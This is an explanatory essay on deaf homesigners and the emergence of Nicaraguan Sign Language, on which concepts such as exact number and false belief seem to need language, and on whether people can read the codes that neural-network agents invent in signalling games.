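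Carrigan and Coppola then recruited four deaf people who had used American Sign Language (ASL) since before the age of five. ASL is unrelated to the homesign systems, and the four signers had never met the homesigners. After six practice items that let them pick up the gestures for "man" and "woman", each signer watched the same recordings as one of the mothers. Each signer outscored that mother, three of them significantly. When the description contained enough information, the ASL signers chose correctly 82 to 100 per cent of the time and the mothers 18 to 80 per cent.

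Carrigan and Coppola think the mothers struggle to process the gestures at speed because they started learning them too late in life. But the mothers could replay each clip, so speed can't fully explain their difficulty. The ASL signers also averaged 15 years of schooling, compared with just over two for the mothers, and were probably more used to watching people sign on video. Carrigan and Coppola reply that the mothers did better with the same pictures when the descriptions were in Spanish. The mothers heard the Spanish live, which may have helped, but one mother had also seen her son's descriptions live years earlier and had understood them no better. The study had no group of educated hearing strangers, so we can't tell how much of the ASL signers' success came from knowing a sign language and how much from the gestures looking like what they stood for.

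This study is the closest thing we have to a human case of outsiders reading an invented system. The ASL signers had not helped create the homesigns and had no dictionary, and the homesigners had never tried to make themselves clear to them. The researchers could check the answers because they knew from the original videos what each message was about. Someone inspecting a self-taught machine would be in much the same position as the ASL signers, and might conclude from this result that long familiarity with a system does not guarantee understanding it.

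The ASL signers had two large advantages over such an inspector. Like the homesigners, they had human brains and bodies and had seen people kiss and paper burn. They also chose from only four pictures, one of which was always right. A picture test, like a probe, can detect only the distinctions that researchers thought of in advance, so it would not have revealed a homesigner's concept that none of the pictures showed.

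### A language from the schools of Managua

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, describe how this changed when an expanded primary school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, followed by a vocational school in 1981. About 50 deaf pupils enrolled at first, and by 1981 there were more than 200. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. The pupils began to gesture to each other, in class and outside it, and their gestures grew into what is now Nicaraguan Sign Language. By 2004 it had about 800 deaf signers.

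*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* separates three processes in this history: isolated children improvised homesigns, then they interacted with other signers, and then new children learned the result and passed it on. Each year's arrivals learned from those already there, and adults largely kept signing as they had in their youth, so researchers could observe successive stages of the language by filming people of different ages.

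Kegl and colleagues asked signers to retell a silent cartoon about a man who glues on feathers and tries to fly. Five signers of the early form of the language, averaging 25 years old, recounted about 27 events. Five signers of the later form, averaging 16, recounted about 45, at nearly twice the speed. The younger signers also used space much more. A signer can assign a character to a point in the air and then move a verb towards or away from that point to show who is doing what to whom. In a larger comparison of 15 signers from each group, this marking of people was equivalent to 9 per cent of all signs in the early form and 42 per cent in the later one.

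In *Children Creating Language* (2001), Senghas and Coppola compared 24 signers aged 7 to 32 and concluded that this grammar arose among the youngest. Bower reports in *Deaf kids establish own sign language* that people who started school after 1983 modified their signs more often and in more intricate ways than earlier pupils, and that the difference was greatest among those who had begun before age seven.

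The 2004 study, published in *Science*, looked at how people describe movement. When a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a street, the wobbling is the manner of its motion and the descent is the path. The two happen together, but spoken languages usually express them in separate words, as English does in "rolling down". Senghas and colleagues showed a cartoon with such events to 30 deaf signers, who had all joined the community by the age of six, and to 10 hearing Spanish speakers. They filmed the participants telling the story, then picked out every expression that conveyed both manner and path.

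| Group | Both in one movement | In separate movements |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers, gesturing while they talk | 100% | 0% |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 73% | 27% |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 32% | 78% |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 38% | 73% |

Some rows add up to more than 100 per cent because one expression can contain both types. In Scientific American's *In Nicaragua, a Language Is Born*, Senghas compared the change to "building with bricks rather than building with clay". The change introduced an ambiguity, because "roll" followed by "descend" might mean that the cat rolled first and then went down. Some signers showed that the two things happened at once by repeating the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll". Signers from all three groups used this pattern, but it never appeared in the hearing speakers' gestures.

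Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, objects that splitting an event into separate signs isn't yet grammar. In a grammar, components recur and combine by rule, and the study did not establish that the separate signs do. Getz adds that mature sign languages usually express manner and path simultaneously, in a single movement built from standard components. On this view, the separate signs are a passing stage, and Nicaraguan signers will eventually recombine manner and path. The slight rise from 32 to 38 per cent fits this prediction, but with ten signers in each group it could easily be chance.

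The review *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports how Turkish homesigners described events that involve both manner (how something moves) and path (where it goes). They fused the two in about half of their descriptions and mostly gave the path alone in the rest. They could express either element separately but rarely expressed them in sequence. Getz's objection is therefore about what counts as grammar, not whether these children distinguish manner from path.

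### Could the children have copied hearing people?

Deaf children borrow from the gestures and facial expressions they see. Hearing Nicaraguans wrinkle their noses to ask "what's up?", and in Nicaraguan Sign Language a nose wrinkle now marks questions. Children may also borrow emblems, which are gestures with a fixed meaning in the wider culture, such as the Nicaraguan gesture for "drink". Flaherty and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 73 per cent of the emblems used by four American homesigning children, and 88 per cent of those used by four Chinese homesigning children, could have come from their mothers. Much of the vocabulary may therefore be borrowed, which raises the objection that the structure might be too.

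Hearing people in Nicaragua gesture a lot, which makes it a good place to test whether homesigning children copy the structure of their gestures from their families. Flaherty and colleagues compared seven homesigning children and their families in Nicaragua with four in the United States. The Nicaraguan relatives gestured to the child without speaking fourteen times as often as the American relatives did. If the children were copying structure, the Nicaraguan children's gestures should have had more of it, and each child's gestures should have resembled their own family's.

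The results gave little support to either prediction. The researchers counted complex sentences, meaning those with more than one proposition, such as "cut the bean, eat the tomato". When their figures for both countries are combined, these made up about 11 per cent of the children's sentences and 5 per cent of their relatives'. They also counted noun phrases that combined two gestures, like the American child's "penny that". The children produced 103 of these in 4,820 noun phrases, and their relatives 3 in 1,065. The Nicaraguan children produced more complex sentences than the American children, especially at older ages, but they were older as a group, which may account for the difference. They produced, if anything, fewer of the two-gesture noun phrases. The children's results did not correlate significantly with their own families' on either measure.

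The noun phrases are the stronger evidence, because the relatives provided almost no examples to copy. But the children rarely produced them either. One American child produced 40 of the 103, and three children produced none. The lack of correlation is weak evidence on its own, because a study of eleven families could detect only a strong relationship. The study also left out gestures that relatives made to each other, which a child could have watched and learned from.

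Still, other comparisons also suggest that the children create this structure themselves. Goldin-Meadow reports that hearing parents' gestures lack homesign's word-like pieces, reusable parts and consistent order, and that parents' responses do not shape the structure of their children's gestures. The mothers in Carrigan and Coppola's study probably could not have taught an order that they failed to understand. In *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology*, Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) compared children's handshapes with those in their mothers' gestures and concluded that the children can create distinct standard forms without an adult model.

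The other half of the objection, that homesigners live in human families, can't be answered this way. Homesigners share meals, jokes and quarrels with people who want to understand them. Carrigan and Coppola accept that this contact may be necessary for a homesign system to develop, even though it doesn't explain the system's structure. They mention three deaf adolescents who seem not to have developed comparable systems, perhaps because they lacked regular company. Goldin-Meadow acknowledges that homesign studies also don't show whether the children's biases are specific to language or part of human thinking in general.

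Deaf children in American, Chinese, Turkish and Nicaraguan homes all separate actions from the things involved in them and use the order of their signs to mark who did what to whom. The children share no language and do not know one another, so these distinctions probably do not come from a particular culture. We cannot tell from homesign, though, whether the distinctions come from the world or the human brain.

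### Invented forms and the concepts behind them

A sign's form can have a different origin from the concept it expresses. Forms vary widely, even between full sign languages. ASL signers furrow their brows when they ask questions like "who?" and "where?", and Kegl and colleagues found that Nicaraguan signers consistently mistook this for anger. Both groups ask questions and get angry, so only the forms differ.

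Languages also show who did what to whom in several ways. Some homesigners put the doer first. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* notes that the first three groups of Nicaraguan signers tended to mention one person per verb, so that "a man hits a woman" becomes something like "man hit, woman get-hit". Later signers could move a single verb between two points in space. All of these methods distinguish the one who acts from the one who is acted on.

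The mothers knew that a man kissing a woman is different from a woman kissing a man, and they had no trouble with the idea in Spanish. They scored low because they could not read it in their own children's gestures. An outsider's failure to read an invented code is therefore not enough to show that the concepts behind it are alien.

A missing form is equally weak evidence of a missing concept. The hearing speakers in Managua always fused manner and path in their gestures, but no one would conclude that they can't tell wobbling from descending. Homesigners also mostly describe people and objects doing visible things, and Carrigan and Coppola observed frequent misunderstandings when conversations were about events beyond the here and now. To find out whether deaf people without a full language lack a concept, such as an exact large number or another person's false belief, researchers have to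 test for it directly, with tasks that don't require a sign for it.

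## Which concepts fail to form without language?

Deaf adults who have never had a full language hold jobs, handle money and keep friends, so they must have many concepts. Researchers have looked for gaps in their concepts of exact numbers above three, other people's false beliefs, and spatial relations such as "left of". A gap in any of these would suggest that a learner needs something from other people to form the concept, in addition to a human brain and experience of the world.

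### Exact numbers

Humans share two ways of judging quantity with other animals. One tracks up to three items exactly, and the other estimates the size of larger sets (Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow, 2013). Neither is enough to reliably tell 14 from 15. The Mundurukú have no words for exact numbers above five, and the Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers at all. Adults in both groups mostly estimate larger sets. But daily life in these communities may seldom call for an exact large number, so the lack of words may not be why they estimate.

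Homesigners in Nicaragua lack number words but live among people who count. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four of them, aged 20 to 29. All four recognised banknotes and coins and could compare their values. When they retold short cartoons, they held up more fingers for larger groups, but often the wrong number; one used nine fingers for ten sheep.

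The researchers then showed the homesigners cards and asked how many things were on each. With unlimited time, they were always right for one, two or three items, but only 44 per cent of the time for larger sets. The experimenter told them when they were wrong and helped them reach the right answer, so they probably understood that they had to give the exact number. In other tasks, they had to lay out as many discs as the experimenter had, or return the same number of knocks on a fist.

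Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school took the same tests to check whether schooling mattered, and two deaf ASL users took them to check whether deafness did. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, instructed the ASL users with the same gestures she had used with the homesigners.

| Correct answers for sets above three | Homesigners | Unschooled hearing adults | Deaf ASL users |
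|---|---|---|---|
| Card shown for one or two seconds | 31% | 34% | 50% |
| Matching a set of discs or knocks | 33% | 91% | 94% |

The homesigners did about as well as the hearing adults in the first task, which left no time to count. In the second task, they did far worse than the hearing adults, who counted.

Another experiment shows that the homesigners understand that even a large set has one particular number, and that removing a single object changes it. The experimenter put between 3 and 20 objects in a box and held up fingers for the number. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, took one out, put it back or doubled the total. The homesigners repeated her original gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number had not changed, and never when it had. They didn't need to perceive the difference between 19 and 20, because they had watched the objects go in and out.

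They lack a dependable way to find out what the number is. They sometimes matched their fingers to visible discs one by one, and when they did, their errors were small. None of them did this with knocks, where it would have helped most, even when two of them answered with toe taps to leave their hands free. They also did not line up their own discs beside the experimenter's.

*Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2013) offers an explanation based on a memory test. Homesigners remembered lists of gestures for objects and actions as well as other people remembered words or signs. They did worse on lists of numbers, and worse still when the numbers were larger. For most people, "four" is a single item to remember. Homesigners seem to remember four raised fingers more like four separate items.

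Psychologists disagree about what supplies the missing step. According to Spelke (2017), *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman favour evolution, while Susan Carey favours cultural history. Elizabeth Spelke herself proposes that children discover the whole numbers by learning a natural language, especially its nouns, its quantifiers and the rules for combining them. The homesigners' results make it hard to believe that evolution is enough. But we can't use them to choose between Carey's and Spelke's explanations, because homesigners have neither a list of counting words nor a language.

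### False beliefs

Counting is a human invention, so it is not very surprising that people who never learned it lack it. It would be more surprising to lack the concept of a mistaken belief, because anyone can watch a person search for something in the wrong place. In a standard test of this concept, children hear a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother, who moves it while he is out. They must then say where Maxi will look for it. Begby recounts in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023) that in the original 1983 experiment no three-year-old reliably gave the right answer, but 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine did.

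In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested adults and adolescents who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language at different stages of its growth. The older ones had learned it as children, when it had few signs for thinking or knowing. Participants described videos of people in various states of mind and completed a story told in pictures. In the story, as Scientific American describes it, one boy leaves the room and another moves a toy. The participant then chooses between a picture of the first boy looking where the toy was and one of him looking where it is now.

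The older signers used few signs for mental states and generally failed the picture test, despite about 25 years of social life. Over the next two years, those whose language developed also got better at the test. Observing change in the same people is better evidence than comparing two groups. Understanding false beliefs could still have come first, since someone who starts to notice them has a new use for a verb like "think". The Transmitter reports that only participants who used such verbs understood false beliefs, which fits with language coming first but doesn't prove it.

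People with little schooling may find picture stories strange, so Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, did not use stories. They offered each participant plates of one, two and four cookies. Everyone chose the four, then found that these were ceramic fakes. A newcomer who had not seen the trick came in, and the participant could earn a little money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In a second trick, a matchbox held a key, and the participant predicted whether the newcomer would pair the box with a candle or a padlock.

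None of the four homesigners predicted the newcomer's mistake on either trick. Three of six signers from the first group of Nicaraguan pupils passed with the cookies and one with the matchbox. Among eight hearing adults with little or no schooling, four passed with the cookies and three with the matchbox. The homesigners had no trouble with related tasks. They knew what a person across a table could see and how an object looked from there, and they could say what an old photograph showed after the scene had changed. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar results. In that study, 34 of 35 participants passed the photograph task, but success on false-belief tasks depended on experience with language.

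Endre Begby, a philosopher, thinks the tests are flawed. The hearing adults did worse than we would expect of five-year-olds, though they work, raise families and gossip like anyone else. Homesigners also behave as if they understand other minds. They make sure a listener is looking before they gesture, and if the listener doesn't understand, they repeat or change the message. Gagne and Coppola answer that the tasks are possible, since some people passed both, and that the wrong answers were not random. Everyone who failed predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, even when that meant pairing a matchbox with a padlock.

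Four of the eight hearing adults failed both tricks. If homesigners were just as likely to fail, all four homesigners would do so about one time in sixteen, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that they differ from other unschooled adults. But homesigners could be good at noticing that a listener is puzzled and still poor at recognizing that the listener believes something untrue, which is harder. The picture test makes it likely that language has some effect, but it doesn't show that anyone lacks the idea of a mind.

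### Left of the coloured wall

Jennie Pyers and colleagues (2010) used the same two generations of signers to study space. Both generations had started learning Nicaraguan Sign Language at the same age, but the second began about ten years later, when the language had more consistent ways to express spatial relations. The experimenters hid an object in a corner of a small room with one distinctively coloured wall, then turned each blindfolded participant around until they were disoriented. To find the object, a person has to combine two facts, such as the wall's colour and whether the corner is to the left or right of it. In a second task, the experimenters rotated a small array while the participant could not see it.

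The younger signers did better on both. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), they matched the average college student, while the older signers scored between them and children. Signers who marked left and right more consistently also searched better after losing their bearings. The older signers were adults in their thirties from the same community, so immaturity can't account for their lower scores. They still outdid children, so a person can evidently make some progress on this kind of problem without consistent spatial signs.

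Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, found something similar in deaf children in Istanbul, whose homesigns did not express spatial relations. When another group of homesigners had to match positions between two sets of shelves, they did worse than hearing children with similar scores on a different mental task.

The effect does not extend to all spatial thinking. Karadöller, Sümer and colleagues (2022), in *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language*, asked deaf signers in Turkey to describe pictures of objects to the left or right of each other, then tested their memory of the pictures. Those who had learned to sign late remembered the pictures as well as those who had signed from birth, and memory did not depend on how often a person mentioned left or right. But all the signers had a language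 by the time they were tested, so the study does not show what happens to people who have none.

### Learning a first language late

Deaf children of signing parents learn to sign at the usual age and pass false-belief tests at about the same age as hearing children. Most deaf children of hearing parents learn to sign later. In an early study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal, 65 per cent of such children failed a simple false-belief test at ages 8 to 13. Deafness can't be the reason, since the children of signing parents are deaf too.

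The delay in understanding false belief may persist after a person learns a language. Begby describes work by Marek Meristo and colleagues (2007) in which late signers did worse on false-belief tests than younger children who had signed from birth, even though the late signers were by then more proficient. In Nicaragua, Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl (2006) found lasting difficulty among people first exposed to a language after the age of ten, while ten of eleven people exposed earlier passed.

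These studies disagree about which part of language matters. Pyers and Senghas tie success to verbs such as "think", but Morgan and Kegl found no significant difference in talk about mental states between those who passed and those who failed. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points to vocabulary and to sentences that contain another sentence, as in "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the cupboard". Both predicted deaf children's success on tests that used hardly any words. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, includes a study of young deaf adults in which the age at which they learned to sign did not predict their scores, although the test's format, probably written, may have hidden a difference. These conflicts leave the mechanism unknown. Begby takes them as a sign that there may be no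 effect to explain, but that goes too far because the studies used different tests on people of different ages.

Late learners may also have lasting trouble with the language itself. *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language* (Berk, 2003) followed two deaf children who were first exposed to ASL at about six, after doctors had mistaken their deafness for intellectual disability. Over three and a half years of filming, they kept having trouble with parts of its grammar, including how verbs agree with subjects and objects. Neither child had been abused, which makes their case easier to interpret than the most famous case of late language learning, which involved abuse.

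The case of Genie is poor evidence about language and concepts. Genie was a hearing girl whom the authorities in Los Angeles found in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life, often tied to a chair, and beat her for making noise. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years and published a book on her in 1977, reported that Genie learned many words but never normal grammar, and that she did well on some non-verbal tests of perception. But Genie had also grown up without play, company or adequate food, and with almost nothing to look at. Researchers never settled whether she had a disability from birth, so any concept she lacked could have several causes.

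Ildefonso had a much more ordinary life. He was a deaf Mexican labourer of 27 with no language when Susan Schaller, an interpreter, met him in Los Angeles in the 1970s. At first he merely copied her signs. In *A Man Without Words* (1991), Schaller describes how she stopped addressing him and instead acted out lessons for an imaginary pupil, until he suddenly grasped that the sign for "cat" stood for cats. He then wanted the names of everything around him. Steven Pinker, who retells the story in *The Language Instinct* (1994), says Ildefonso learned to add on paper in three minutes. Schaller met other adults without language through Ildefonso, and Pinker describes them mending locks, playing cards and telling each other long stories in mime.

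Ildefonso learned arithmetic surprisingly fast, given the homesigners' trouble with sets above three. His speed suggests that a person can go 27 years without a way of counting and still be ready to learn one, which would mean that he lacked exact number because of his upbringing rather than his brain. But this is one teacher's account, published over a decade after the events. Nobody tested Ildefonso's grasp of number before the lessons began, so he may have known more than he could show.

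### Does language supply concepts or make them easier to use?

Language may create some concepts, or it may only make existing ones easier to remember, combine and apply. English speakers who have to keep repeating words to themselves while matching large sets resort to estimating. They have the concept of exact number but can't use it well while their inner speech is occupied, so failing a test doesn't prove that someone lacks the concept.

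Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language and thought are separate. Part of their evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some of them can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, play chess, work out causes and judge what somebody else is thinking. Brain imaging also supports their view. MIT News reports that the brain's language machinery is not really engaged when people think. They conclude that language passes on what people know and reflects the sophistication of human thought, but does not produce that sophistication.

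The evidence from aphasia strongly suggests that adults can reason without using language at the time. It is much weaker evidence about how they became able to, because people with aphasia typically had decades of language before they lost it. Someone may need counting words to learn what "seven" means but still be able to do sums after losing those words. Homesigners are the better test of that possibility, and they do have trouble with exact numbers, which is consistent with the findings on aphasia.

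The linguist Jeffrey Watumull replies more radically in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (2024). He argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. His argument rests on aesthetics and on a theory of grammar, the minimalist program. It doesn't explain how a man who can't follow a sentence plays chess. If "thought" meant only the kind that grammar builds, such cases wouldn't contradict the claim, but the claim would also tell us little about which concepts need language.

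The role of language probably differs from one concept to another. Language seems mostly to help with spatial concepts, since adults with few spatial signs still do better than children. With number, it seems to supply something people need in order to count. The homesigners know that every set has an exact size, but none of them invented a way to count, despite years of handling money among people who do. Language could play either role in understanding false belief. If the failures on false belief are real, they count against the idea that words only label groupings already learned from experience, because homesigners have had plenty of chances to see people act on mistakes.

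### Missing concepts and alien ones

None of these people seems to have replaced the missing concept with something unrecognisable, and we can describe in ordinary words what each of them did instead. The homesigners' wrong answers about number clustered around the right ones, as anyone's do after a quick glance. With the discs in full view, they were wrong on 39 per cent of the larger sets, but never by more than one or two. Those who failed the false-belief tests predicted that the newcomer would act on what was true rather than on what the newcomer believed, a mistake that three-year-olds everywhere make.

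These tests, like the four-picture test that the mothers and ASL signers took, could miss an alien concept, so the errors are more informative than the score. If homesigners had been sorting the discs by some principle of their own, their answers should have differed from the target in ways that estimation doesn't predict, but their errors were consistent with estimation.

Similarly, if a probe finds no trace of a human concept in a self-taught network, the network may have an alien concept instead, or it may have no concept and rely on something cruder. Its mistakes can help distinguish these cases. A homesigner's counting errors are easy to recognise because a homesigner who can't count falls back on a sense of quantity that every human brain has. But a network may share no such fallback with us, so its errors could be hard to interpret even where it has merely failed to learn something.

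## When artificial agents invent a code, can people read it?

Artificial agents that develop their own signals are closer to a self-taught machine than homesigners are. They are also easier to study, because researchers know exactly what input each agent received, can record every message, and can change a message to see what happens. On the convergence view, agents that describe many varied objects through a narrow channel should develop distinctions people recognise.

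### The signalling game

Most of these experiments use a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One agent is the speaker and the other is the listener. A round has four steps:

1. The speaker sees an object, such as a red circle.
2. The speaker sends a message of one or more symbols. The symbols come from a fixed set and have no meaning at the start.
3. The listener receives the message and tries to pick the object out of a line-up that includes others.
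4. If the choice is right, both agents earn the same reward.

Both agents are neural networks. At first the speaker sends random symbols and the listener guesses. When a guess happens to be right, training makes the speaker slightly more likely to send that message for that object, and the listener slightly more likely to choose that object when it receives that message. Over many thousands of rounds, these small changes add up to a shared code. In a variant called the reconstruction game, the listener has no line-up to choose from and must produce a full description of the object.

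The reward depends only on whether the listener succeeds. Nothing in the game favours a code that a third party could follow.

### A score for codes built from parts

Compositional codes are the easiest for people to read, because we can learn the symbols for red and circle separately and then understand combinations we have never seen. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) surveys about ten years of this research and finds two dominant ways to measure compositionality. One is to test whether the agents can communicate about new combinations of familiar attributes. The other is a score called topographic similarity.

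Topographic similarity is the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among messages. To calculate it, researchers take every pair of objects and count the attributes on which the two differ. They then count how many symbols they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one object's message into the other's. If similar objects have similar messages, the two counts rise and fall together and the score is close to 1.

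Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, and the agents use this code: red circle = aa, red square = ab, blue circle = ba, blue square = bb. The first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Now swap the two blue messages, so that blue circle = bb and blue square = ba.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Letters that differ, original code | Letters that differ, swapped code |
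|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the original code, the message distances equal the meaning distances, so the score is 1. In the swapped code, each column still averages 4/3. The products of each pair's deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3. The score is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5.

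Both codes work perfectly in the game because each object has its own message. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, of which 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5. Agents that settled on a code by chance would have a one-in-three chance of getting a compositional one. That chance is much smaller in a larger world. Three attributes with four values each make 64 objects, and three-symbol messages drawn from a set of four symbols provide exactly one message per object. Of the roughly 10^89 ways to assign those messages, only 82,944 give each attribute its own position and each value its own symbol.

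A code with a low score can still be readable. In the swapped code, the first letter still gives the colour, and the second is "a" for red circles and blue squares. That grouping has the same structure as Goodman's "grue". It seems unnatural, but anyone could learn it in a minute.

The score can also be low for codes that people read easily. Bailey and colleagues give the example of "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound", which mean nearly the same thing but share few letters. Synonyms, free word order and negation all lower the score, though every human language has some of these. Like a probe, the score covers only attributes that researchers listed in advance, so a code that was perfectly regular in other attributes could look like noise.

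### The first codes

By 2017 several groups had reported that agents playing such games developed, without human supervision, codes that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, suspected that the design of the games was responsible. In their game, two agents held a short conversation about one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. Only the answerer saw the object. The questioner had to report two of its attributes, for instance colour and shape, and could ask two one-symbol questions, each of which got a one-symbol answer.

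Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. A questioner guessing at random would get both attributes right about 6 per cent of the time.

| What the agents could use | Both attributes right, familiar objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 symbols each | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 symbols for questions, 12 for answers | 100% | 38.5% |
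| 3 symbols for questions, 4 for answers, and an answerer without memory | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of numbers that identified the whole object. A red filled triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. This is a codebook with no entries for objects the agents have not seen.

The questioner used its first question to tell the answerer which two attributes mattered, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible combinations. The same answer symbol meant different things depending on the task and on whether it came first or second. The agents used this code even though their twelve answer symbols were exactly enough for one word per colour, shape and style.

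A readable code appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and wiped its memory after each exchange. The answerer could no longer tell whether a question was the first or the second, so each symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner sent X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and after X the answer 1 always meant blue. A person with a small table of these meanings could follow any conversation between the two agents.

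The agents could use a readable code, but they adopted one only after the researchers had removed their other options. The answerer also received colour, shape and style as three separate inputs, so the agents never had to discover that objects have colours. The experiment therefore tested how they would encode distinctions that people had already drawn.

In human languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones. Another early experiment found the opposite in messages between artificial agents. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a speaker 1,000 inputs to name, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. The most common input came up 13 per cent of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could have up to 30 symbols. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the most common inputs got the longest messages,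 and the average length, weighted by frequency, was 29.4 symbols. The thousand most common English words, weighted the same way, average 3.68 letters. The agents also tended to repeat the same symbol over and over.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener. Speakers did not favor long messages before training, but long messages produced more distinct patterns of activity in untrained listeners, which made them easier to tell apart. A 30-symbol word takes a human speaker effort, but nothing discouraged the artificial speaker from using one. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and common inputs got shorter messages. The inputs were 1,000 numbered items with no attributes, so the strangeness was entirely in the form of the messages and not in any concepts they expressed.

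### Codes that work without readable parts

In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) used the reconstruction game to test whether agents that can describe new combinations must have a code with reusable parts. Their objects had two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 values, and they kept back a tenth of the combinations for testing. When there were enough possible objects, the agents described new combinations almost perfectly, without the restrictions that Kottur and colleagues had needed. The 64 objects in that earlier study were probably too few for the agents to learn that attributes combine freely.

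However, the codes were often not compositional. In one set-up, objects had two attributes with 100 values each, and each message had three symbols. Among the agents that got more than 98 per cent of new combinations right, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

The researchers tested one of the more regular codes by shuffling symbols between messages and measuring what the listener could still recover. The listener recovered the first attribute 89 per cent of the time with only the third symbol intact, and the second attribute 68 per cent of the time with only the second symbol intact. The first symbol was almost useless alone, but when it was intact alongside either of the others, the listener recovered the matching attribute 100 per cent of the time. The second and third symbols worked much like words, and the first resolved their ambiguities. A person could learn to read most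 of this code but would still misread many messages.

Chaabouni and colleagues also looked for a correlation between compositionality and success on new combinations in 141 set-ups, and found a significant one in only four. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most set-ups had about ten runs, and with so few, only a very strong correlation of about 0.8 would be significant. The individual codes that scored 0.11 and still worked are more convincing, because one such code is enough to show that agents can do without a compositional code.

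In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) asked whether a compositional code has any advantage in itself. They wrote two codes by hand for objects with two attributes, each numbered from 1 to 31. The plain code used the two numbers as they were, while the mixed code used their difference and their sum, both wrapped around to stay between 1 and 31. An object with attributes 5 and 3 would be "5, 3" in the plain code and "2, 8" in the mixed one. Neither number in the mixed code reveals anything about either attribute on its own, but the two together determine both attributes.

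A listener then learned one of the codes for one of two tasks. When it had to report the original attributes, it got 97 per cent of new objects right with the plain code and 8 per cent with the mixed code. When it had to report the difference and the sum, it got 6 per cent right with the plain code and 97 per cent with the mixed code. It also learned each task faster with the code that gave higher accuracy, so the task determined which code was simple. Kharitonov and Baroni suggest that the field's interest in compositional codes may be a human bias.

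Auersperger and Pecina (2022) reply in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* that tasks in the world are not random. The same factors come up in many situations and matter separately for many purposes, which is why languages have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing". This is the convergence argument again, and it suggests that an agent with a single narrow task is the least likely to have a code we can read.

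Auersperger and Pecina also thought the earlier tests were too easy, because the agents had seen every attribute value in many combinations. They limited one value to three training examples, then tested the agents on other combinations containing it. Agents with the design Chaabouni and colleagues had used never succeeded. Agents with a different internal design sometimes did, but never with a code that scored low on topographic similarity. Many agents with fairly compositional codes also failed, usually because they replaced the rare value with the same wrong one every time. Agents may therefore need a compositional code to generalize when examples are scarce, though not when they are plentiful.

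### Larger agents and newer training

Kottur and colleagues got a readable code by limiting what the agents could remember and send. This raised the worry that more capable agents would develop less readable codes. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, explain why with a grid of five shapes and five colours. Agents that give each of the 25 objects its own message need only 5 bits per message but have to remember 25 entries. A compositional code takes 6 bits, three each for shape and colour, but only 10 entries. Agents with plenty of memory would seem to have no reason to use the longer message.

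Resnick and colleagues varied the agents' size from about 70,000 to 1.5 million adjustable connections, in a world of a million possible objects. As expected, the smallest agents succeeded only if the channel was wide enough for a compositional code. The large agents had room to memorise what they saw in training, but they did not develop less compositional codes, so the researchers found no sign of the upper limit on size they had predicted.

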